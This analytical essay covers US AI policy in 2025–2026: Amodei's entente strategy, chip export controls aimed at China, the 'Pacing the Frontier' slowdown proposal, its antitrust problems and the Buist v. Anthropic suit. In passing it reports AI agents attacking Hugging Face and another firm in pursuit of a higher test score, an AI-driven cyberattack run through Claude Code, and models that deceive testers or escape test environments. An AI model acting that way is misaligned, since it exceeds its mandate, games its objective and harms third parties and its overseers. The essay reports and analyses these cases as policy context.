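In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" strategy, which he credited to a RAND draft. Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) quotes the central passage. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, develop the technology quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the technology's benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War.

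The passage describes a contest and expresses hope for lasting dominance, but it does not mention regulation. Amodei addressed regulation in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The host, Jordan Schneider, asked how someone who had warned about racing had come to support export controls. Amodei recalled opponents of recent American bills arguing that if the country slowed itself down, China would "just jump ahead and beat us". He called this argument "absolutely correct".

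In saying so, he accepted that rules could materially slow American developers and that China would not face a similar slowdown (premises 3 and 4). He did not say how much any particular bill would slow them, or conclude that the country should do without rules. He wanted the government to widen the American lead with export controls and then use part of it to make American systems safe. He suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months on this and still be ahead. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

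The plan needs a long lead over China. Most estimates in 2026 put the lead at three to nine months, so using six months of it would leave little or nothing.

Amodei also argued that competition between American companies was easier to manage than competition between countries. Congress can bind all the companies with one law, so a company that takes precautions knows its competitors must take them too. No authority can bind the United States and China in this way, and he described them as being in a "Hobbesian international anarchy". He thought only very convincing evidence of danger could persuade both governments to stop, and he told advocates of a pause that producing that evidence should be their main task.

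Amodei repeated much of this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed in January. He wrote that if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would "simply keep going". But he treated light regulation differently. He recommended starting with transparency laws, which he thought would not disrupt the economy in a heavy-handed way, and adding stricter rules as evidence of danger accumulated.

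The essay also gives a rare figure for the cost of a safety measure. Anthropic's filter for detecting and blocking help with bioweapons adds close to 5 percent to the cost of serving customers for some models. Anthropic has remained a leading developer while paying for the filter, which is some evidence against the idea that safety measures inevitably make a company fall behind. But the figure covers the cost of running models, not the speed of developing new ones. Amodei fears that companies could remove such filters to save money, and gives this as a reason for legislation.

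### The case for export controls

Anthropic has made its case about China mostly by arguing for export controls. In December 2025 its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee that China had more electricity, more science graduates and far more manufacturing capacity than the United States, but had one serious weakness, which was chips (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He said the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and manufacturers made perhaps a hundred times as many of them.

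Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chhabra's figures imply that China produces about a quarter of one percent as much as the American side. Either figure would mean a severe shortage. The two comparisons cover different companies and years, but a sixteenfold difference suggests that nobody outside China knows its output very precisely.

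Critics of the controls have several objections, and Amodei and Anthropic have answered most of them:

- *China will build its own chips.* Amodei told ChinaTalk that this was probably true over 10 to 15 years. But he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030, so a delay of a few years would be enough. Anthropic adds that Beijing began its largest chip programmes before the controls existed.
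- *Smugglers will get around the controls.* DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips, some of them smuggled. Amodei thought the controls could not prevent purchases on that scale but could prevent a company from acquiring a million chips, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.
- *A shortage will make Chinese researchers more inventive.* Anthropic replies that finding more efficient methods itself takes many experiments, and therefore a lot of computing power.

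Amodei dismissed the argument that selling chips helps America win by spreading its technology. He compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

The results so far are the weakest point in Anthropic's case. The United States has restricted chip sales since October 2022, yet Chinese models were still only months behind in 2026. Anthropic blames smuggling, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and their distillation of American models. It thinks the lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months if the government stopped all this. It also cites a study's estimate that stronger controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China. Scott Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which almost exactly matches Anthropic's prediction. But the United States already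 has about seven times China's share of the world's AI computing power, and its lead is much shorter than Alexander's conversion would suggest.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. It points out that it has given up some business too. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world with majority owners based in China.

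### How Anthropic described the contest

Anthropic has been inconsistent about calling the contest a race. In May 2026 it wrote that the word falsely suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. Five months earlier, Chhabra had told the Senate, "The race is ours to lose". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Anthropic's prediction, in a presentation to investors, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That prediction was about companies rather than countries, but it rests on the same idea of a permanent lead.

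Neither the testimony nor the May paper argues that domestic safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. The paper treats such thinking as one of the dangers of a close contest, warning that governments could become "reluctant to enact policies to encourage responsible AI". It also predicts that companies in that situation would release models sooner, without prudent testing.

Chhabra's most striking example supports the case for domestic regulation at least as well as the case for competing with China. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. The AI had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work autonomously. Chhabra used the attack to show what was at stake in the competition with China. But the attackers used an American model, so a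 longer American lead would not have stopped them. Better safeguards or monitoring might have.

### The Open Philanthropy network

Safety advocates' most consequential action on China was probably helping to bring about the chip controls. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded CSET and RAND. It also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed people with AI expertise in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

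According to Transformer, WIRED traced the key work on the October 2022 controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and served on the National Security Commission on AI. Two others, Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers. Chhabra later joined Anthropic, and Amodei thanked Buchanan for comments on his January 2026 essay and Matheny for comments on his June 2026 essay.

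These connections show that a small group of people who knew one another worked on the same policy, but not that Open Philanthropy directed that policy. The National Security Commission had also recommended controls on chip-making equipment, and defence officials had their own reasons to want them.

The belief among Biden's advisers that human-level AI was near and would bring lasting dominance had circulated among people who worry about catastrophic risk. This is the best evidence that the safety camp fed the race narrative inside the government. But according to Transformer, such ideas became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The chip controls came a month earlier, so the later spread of these ideas cannot explain the original decision to impose them.

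Officials who held these beliefs also did not treat them as a reason to avoid domestic rules. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety while his administration was tightening the chip controls. The companies that later wanted the order revoked had to argue against it themselves.

### Advocates who rejected the race

Other safety researchers opposed talk of a race early on. In 2018, the year Facebook took the China argument to Congress, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that such talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They worried about the narrative itself as well as an actual race, and Ó hÉigeartaigh still opposed such talk in his 2026 study.

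In 2023, Helen Toner and two co-authors directly disputed the claim that regulation would make America lose its lead. Toner worked at CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded, so the same funder supported both the institution most closely associated with the chip controls and one of the clearest rebuttals of the China argument. The rebuttal is weaker now that Chinese models are only months behind, but its point about China's dependence on American research has held up better.

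Tegmark, a physicist who studies AI safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the entente strategy itself. He argued that if the West raced to build human-level AI, China almost certainly would too, and both would neglect safety in order to win. He called this a "suicide race" because developers were closer to building such AI than to controlling it. If so, both countries would lose once either one built it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

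Tegmark also proposed domestic regulation that would not wait for an agreement with China. Governments would allow "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, once it met national safety standards. Human-level AI would have to wait until its developers could show with numbers that they could control it, much as regulators already ask jet engine makers for failure rates. He noted that countries regulate drugs and aircraft out of self-interest, not as a favour to their rivals, and thought the United States and China would regulate AI for the same reason.

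The comparison with drugs is helpful for many AI products but less so for the danger that worries Tegmark most. A country can keep an unsafe foreign drug out of its pharmacies, but it cannot protect itself that way from a superintelligent system that another country has built and lost control of. National standards would therefore be enough only if China adopted strict ones too. Tegmark expects it to, since losing control of AI would threaten the Chinese government as much as anyone else. Amodei doubts that anyone could persuade China to stop.

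Tegmark and Amodei both think that people could lose control of advanced AI, but they disagree about how likely it is. A reader who commented on Tegmark's essay identified a second disagreement, over whether losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule is the greater danger. Someone who fears permanent dictatorship more will accept some risk of an accident to stay ahead, even if they agree with much of what Tegmark says.

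Tegmark later wrote that the safety community had increasingly split into two camps, one of which wanted to "race to superintelligence safely". In a reply, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a forum poster complained that the racing camp had most of the money and influence in effective altruism, a movement that supports much of the work on AI risk. The poster no longer really identified with the movement for that reason. This is one disaffected person's impression, but it matches the prominence of Anthropic and Open Philanthropy in Washington.

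### The rules that Amodei supported

Amodei's record on bills is more favourable to regulation than his remark to ChinaTalk suggests. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047 and wrote two public letters about it. His explanation in 2026, which did not mention China, was that a law written before the dangers were clear might create pointless work and miss the most important risks.

In June 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in The New York Times against the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him as calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He also described the motives behind it as "understandable", including the fear that inconsistent state laws could weaken America's ability to compete with China. He treated the China argument as a reasonable concern but opposed the most sweeping measure its supporters had proposed. Anthropic later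 supported SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and a similar bill, SB 315, in Illinois.

A year later, Amodei asked for much more. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory tests of the most powerful models by qualified outsiders. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He compared this to the requirement that the Federal Aviation Administration approve new aircraft designs. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that the plan went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

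A power to block releases could delay American models far more than a duty to publish a safety policy would. Amodei did not estimate the delay. He was no less worried about China than before, and in the same essay he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But his view of the danger had changed. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find serious software vulnerabilities, as proof that the risks had arrived. He still accepted that a delay could do harm, but now thought that going without rules would do more (premise 5). Calls for pacing followed in July and September.

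### Did companies learn the argument from safety advocates?

Technology companies did not get the argument from Aschenbrenner or Amodei, whose essays *Situational Awareness* and *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared in 2024. Facebook had the argument ready in April 2018, and the industry's trade group set it out at length in September 2021. In 2023, Marc Andreessen, who dismissed most warnings about catastrophic risk, named Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI.

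When Amodei told ChinaTalk that the argument was correct, he was responding to a point that opponents of legislation had already made.

Safety advocates could still have made an existing argument more persuasive. A warning about China is more credible from someone who wants regulation than from a company trying to avoid it. An opponent of a safety bill could quote Amodei's two words of agreement and leave out the rest of his answer. Nobody can say how often this happened, or how much the advocates influenced these debates, without searching lobbying letters, testimony and floor speeches for citations of them and checking whether any legislator changed position after hearing one.

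The Trump administration's arguments suggest that opponents of regulation did not need the safety advocates' ideas. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the notion that human-level AI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks defines winning as the worldwide use of American technology, a goal that does not depend on a belief in superintelligence or lasting dominance.

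In the elections of 2026, Anthropic's $40 million went to the network that supports stricter rules.

### Did export controls make domestic rules easier to defend?

In principle, export controls counter the China argument by making premise 4 false, because the lead shrinks only by the difference between the American slowdown and the Chinese one. A rule that slows the United States by 2 percent would not change the lead if the controls also slowed China by 2 percent. To make up for a six-month American pause within two years, the controls would have to slow China by 25 percent, or six months out of 24.

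This is the same reasoning as Amodei's buffer, and it is sound within limits. It also shows that moderate rules need only slightly effective controls, so an advocate of a law like SB 53 could have defended it without predicting a two-year lead. Only a long delay needs controls as effective as those Anthropic hopes for.

The politics are less favourable to safety rules, because advocates sought support for the controls by telling officials that losing to China would be a disaster. An official who believes this may support the controls and then reject any rule that could slow an American company. Chhabra urged senators to keep "as large of a lead as possible", and a senator who took that literally would never agree to give up part of the lead for safety.

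The record so far shows neither effect clearly. The Biden administration had chip controls and a safety order at the same time. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later, both while the controls were in force. The Trump administration revoked the safety order and took a more favourable view of chip sales, so domestic rules and export controls weakened together. The cushion that the controls gave the country does not seem to have made opponents of domestic rules more willing to accept them.

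Controls could also affect whether China will agree to rules of its own. Anthropic thinks a large American lead would give the United States more influence over Chinese safety practices. Tegmark thinks an attempt to win would push China to race. Amodei said in 2025 that, as he understood it, Chinese officials had shown little interest in talks about AI safety, which is consistent with both views. In 2026, according to Transformer, The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official discussions on AI, so the controls had not made talks impossible.

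Anthropic's defence is that it always wanted controls and regulation together. In its statement on the AI summit in Paris in early 2025, Anthropic asked for democracies to lead in AI and for governments to pay more attention to the technology's security risks. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic had pushed hard for both chip controls and judicious regulation, and that American policymakers had largely rejected them. But Anthropic did not give the two equal weight on every occasion:

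| Statement | Request concerning China | Request concerning American developers |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk interview, early 2025 | Broader chip controls | No specific rule |
| Chhabra's testimony, December 2025 | Stricter controls on chips, equipment and remote access | Voluntary testing and disclosure |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | No sales of chips, chip-making tools or data centres | Transparency laws first, stricter rules later |
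| *2028*, May 2026 | Tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation | No safety rule |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | Tighter controls, coordinated with allies | Mandatory testing and a power to block releases |

In his essays for a general audience, Amodei asks for both strict controls and binding safety rules at home. The documents devoted to competition with China include requests for strict controls but not for such rules. Their subject explains some of the difference, since a Senate subcommittee on East Asia does not write domestic safety law. Still, a senator who relied only on Chhabra's testimony would have learned that the United States must win and that voluntary standards were enough for American companies. The testimony did not explain Amodei's view that one reason to have a lead is to be able to slow down.

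## Should AI companies be allowed to agree to slow down?

If the leading American AI companies agreed to slow down, they might break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreeing to improve products more slowly than competition would demand could count. Facebook and its allies had opposed antitrust action to keep large companies from being broken up, but in 2026 people who feared a catastrophe asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that companies could slow down.

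Courts condemn the most obvious restraints on competition, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Safety does not fit easily into either category. The Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the National Society of Professional Engineers would make it hard for an AI company to argue that competition itself is dangerous.

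Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by continuing, because it gets ahead if the others slow down and avoids falling behind if they don't. A binding agreement would solve this problem.

Price-fixing solves a similar problem. All the shops in a town would earn more by keeping prices high, but each gains by undercutting the rest. Antitrust law deliberately bars them from agreeing on prices because customers benefit from the competition. The argument for treating AI differently is that hasty development could harm everyone, including people who never bought the product.

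### From the July statement to the September essay

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI so that safety measures can catch up. More than 1,100 people signed on the first day, nearly half of them from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

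The signatories wrote that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so they wanted international coordination from the start. The Decoder noted that some of them added personal comments, which showed that they did not agree about everything. In response to the statement, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended that the government use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. It also wanted Congress to ensure that companies could build data centres in America, so it evidently saw no conflict between preparing to slow down and trying to stay ahead.

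The subject had become urgent after a security breach in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and another firm. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test and had not been told to attack either company. OpenAI paused its training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare, according to Axios.

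On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

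He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
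3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that they comply.

Only the second step requires competitors to agree with one another, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of it would be legally difficult. He wrote that the government should mediate the companies' discussions or at least permit them through "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

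He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He was not asking companies to stop training models, and he wrote that coordination would provide this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The promise about commercial advantage was meant to reassure companies, but it could worry an antitrust lawyer. If all the companies slow down and keep their places, customers wait longer for better products and no competitor gains by serving them sooner.

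Three rivals endorsed the essay within hours, according to the timeline in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work, and pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body.

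Mok thought the replies seemed almost coordinated. He did not dismiss the executives' sincerity, but stressed that they also had large competitive, financial and political interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position loses less than a company trying to catch up if a slowdown preserves everyone's place.

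### The government's reply

The Trump administration objected to helping either China or the companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned about a Chinese lead in AI, and Amodei wrote in his essay that he agreed with Bessent about the "grave danger" it would pose. They therefore agreed on premise 1, that the two countries compete in a technology that matters for security, and on the stakes. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", the Associated Press reported.

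In late September Trump hosted Xi Jinping on a state visit, and the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). His refusal strengthened the argument that American companies shouldn't slow down because China would keep going. The obvious remedy was to ask China to slow down too, and only the government could do that.

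On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies instead signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence, which dealt with internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, dismissed the accord, calling self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

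The administration was willing to have six competitors publicly commit to the same kinds of safety practice in the accord, but it would not help them limit how fast they improved their products.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, had raised the antitrust objection two weeks earlier, saying that when companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at once, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought the companies wanted barriers against new competitors. Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The administration later described the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article also reported that companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption,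 which goes further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

A slowdown by itself is an odd way to keep out competitors, because it gives companies outside the agreement a chance to catch up. Ferguson's objection is stronger if the slowdown comes with regulations that small companies cannot afford to follow. American start-ups would then face new barriers while the leading companies slowed down, but Chinese companies working at home would not. The two official objections are therefore compatible, because the plan could protect Anthropic and OpenAI from American start-ups and still expose them to competition from DeepSeek.

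Ferguson's remarks, as Reuters reported them, did not mention China. Critics of concentrated power could have made the same argument. Khan and Ferguson, who led the FTC under presidents of different parties, both distrusted the companies' motives.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and that this made their subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that they seek a jury trial, an order to stop the conduct, and triple damages.

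Antitrust plaintiffs usually have to find evidence of a secret deal, but the complaint in Buist v. Anthropic relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. For confirmation, it cites OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said on 15 September that his company's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier.

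The plaintiffs also use the request for a waiver against the companies. They argue that Amodei would not have raised the need for one unless he knew the coordination was legally risky. They cite as proof of intent Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. If a court accepts these arguments, companies will have a reason to avoid discussing antitrust problems in public, which would make it harder for outsiders to supervise their cooperation.

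The public statements are weaker evidence of an agreement than the plaintiffs suggest. Musk's three words did not commit SpaceXAI to anything, and Hassabis said the details were unsettled. A company can share a competitor's opinion without promising to act on it. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows that three of the companies were in contact, but they could have been discussing security tests rather than the pace of development. The plaintiffs would also have to show that products became worse, or arrived later, than they otherwise would have. They sued less than a week after the alleged agreement, which left little time for that to happen.

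The complaint does not allege that the companies' fears are fake. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, said AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled its safety. The Associated Press reported that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, only to their going ahead without either.

The case was less than three months old at the start of December. Defendants in such a case normally begin by asking the judge to dismiss it. The judge would then have to decide whether the public statements, if accurate, could plausibly amount to an agreement, but not yet whether the agreement was justified.

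### Do the companies need an exemption?

Amodei thinks some of the coordination he wants needs government support. Altman said OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but did not believe it had to wait for an exemption or a law "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The two may be talking about different kinds of cooperation.

Companies probably face little legal risk if they share information about how their models deceive testers or escape test environments, provided they leave out prices, customers and release plans. Competitors in many industries also write technical standards together, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason. A joint promise to withhold any model that fails a shared test is riskier, because it can keep a product off the market. A limit on how quickly models may improve is the riskiest, because it restricts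 quality directly and applies even to a model that has passed every test. Altman's view is plausible for the first two kinds of cooperation. Amodei's second step includes the last kind, for which a waiver would matter most.

A limit on progress would also need a measure that lets each company check whether the others are complying. Such monitoring is desirable in a safety agreement, but cartels need it too, because they collapse when members cheat unnoticed.

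Even then, a waiver from an enforcement agency might not be enough. The Justice Department can tell companies it does not intend to challenge a proposed agreement, but private parties can still sue. Full protection from a lawsuit like Buist would generally require an act of Congress, or an agreement under a law that already provides a defence.

The Defense Production Act makes an antitrust exception for government-sponsored agreements. Officials must supervise the process, and the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not achieve the same purpose. It is unclear whether an agreement to slow down would count as serving national defence, and the government would also have to want one.

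Antimonopoly critics reject the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" and suggest how to structure safety talks until "real leadership" arrives in Washington. They are concerned with who governs the pace of AI, so they can accept that companies need to discuss safety without trusting those companies to run the discussions. Karpf likewise asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

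Public supervision would answer much of this criticism. If officials attended the meetings, published records of them and approved any limits, it would be harder for companies to use a safety agreement to divide up customers or exclude a start-up. But this would work only if officials were willing and able to supervise. The administration had just told the companies to police themselves, and an agency with few AI specialists would depend on the companies to explain what was dangerous. In 1981 Judge Greene found that the Defense Department had relied on AT&T in much the same way.

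Supervision also does nothing about China. A perfectly honest agreement between American companies would still slow only those companies.

### Can the United States slow down and stay ahead?

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of the lead their companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead.

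This limit is hard to reconcile with the year or two of extra time that Amodei hopes for, since most estimates put the American lead at three to nine months. Suppose American developers spread 12 months of progress over 24 months. They gain a year for safety work and lose a year of progress. China must then lose some progress as well, or it will overtake them:

| American lead at the start | Progress China must lose to end level | Chinese slowdown over 24 months |
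|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 37.5% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 25% |
| 9 months | 3 months | 12.5% |

Under these figures, the slowdown would use up the whole American lead. The United States would keep all of it only if China also slowed down by half. The second step of Amodei's plan can therefore provide a few months by itself, but a year or two would require slowing China too.

China's AI development might also slow in three ways. China could agree to slow down, which is Amodei's third step. Export controls, which Amodei wants to keep, could hold it back. Finally, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the American slowdown could itself slow China, because Chinese developers learn from American models. The paper also suggests that the United States might begin with domestic regulation and later extend it into an international agreement.

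The plan is therefore coherent if at least one of these methods works well enough, but its steps can interfere with one another. American officials would be asking Beijing to slow down while denying it chips to preserve an American lead. Beijing might reasonably object to an agreement that leaves it permanently second. But a country that cannot win a race has more reason to agree to end it. Each side would also have to check that the other was complying. Outsiders can test Chinese open-weight models, because anyone can download them, but not a model that a Chinese company or the government keeps secret.

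Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He objects that Amodei never explains what it means to lead. One country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories and weapons, and a higher benchmark score does not give a country more drones. He argues that the lead that matters is a specific difference in ability that changes what one side can do to the other. If he is right, "slow down by the size of the lead" is a poor rule, because there is no single lead to measure. A country could be months ahead in cyberattacks and behind in robotics.

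Bauschard also finds a contradiction in the essay. He argues that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet imagines Chinese AI as an obedient weapon of the state. This is not quite fair to Amodei. The passage Bauschard quotes says Chinese projects would run the same risk of losing control, and then considers what might happen if they avoided it. But the passage assumes that American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks, and the rest of Amodei's essay is about how much trouble they are having.

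Bauschard's most serious objection is that a large lead, which Amodei thinks provides time for safety, could look to Beijing like the last chance to act. He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American development before the advantage became lasting.

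Amodei told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war while denying that he is doing so. Amodei's tone may matter less than what he offers. An agreement that bound both countries equally would be easier to defend in Beijing than one that American companies designed to preserve their lead.

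### Asking Congress instead

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to ask for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development completely, and pacing. He restated his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and praised the White House for the hotline.

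A law limiting the pace of AI development would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies could slow down without making promises to their competitors. Elected officials would set the pace, which many of the antimonopoly critics also want. But the argument about competition with China would apply in full to such a law, because Congress cannot bind Chinese companies in China.

Amodei tried to limit that objection by distinguishing pacing from a pause. He wrote in the second essay that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that a week later he said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and that he warned against delays by the United States alone. A legislator could fairly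 ask him how much pacing can slow development before it becomes the kind of delay he warns against.

Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals drew a cool response outside Anthropic. Their prospects may improve when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Democratic leaders have supported calls for an AI bill, though the White House may resist one.
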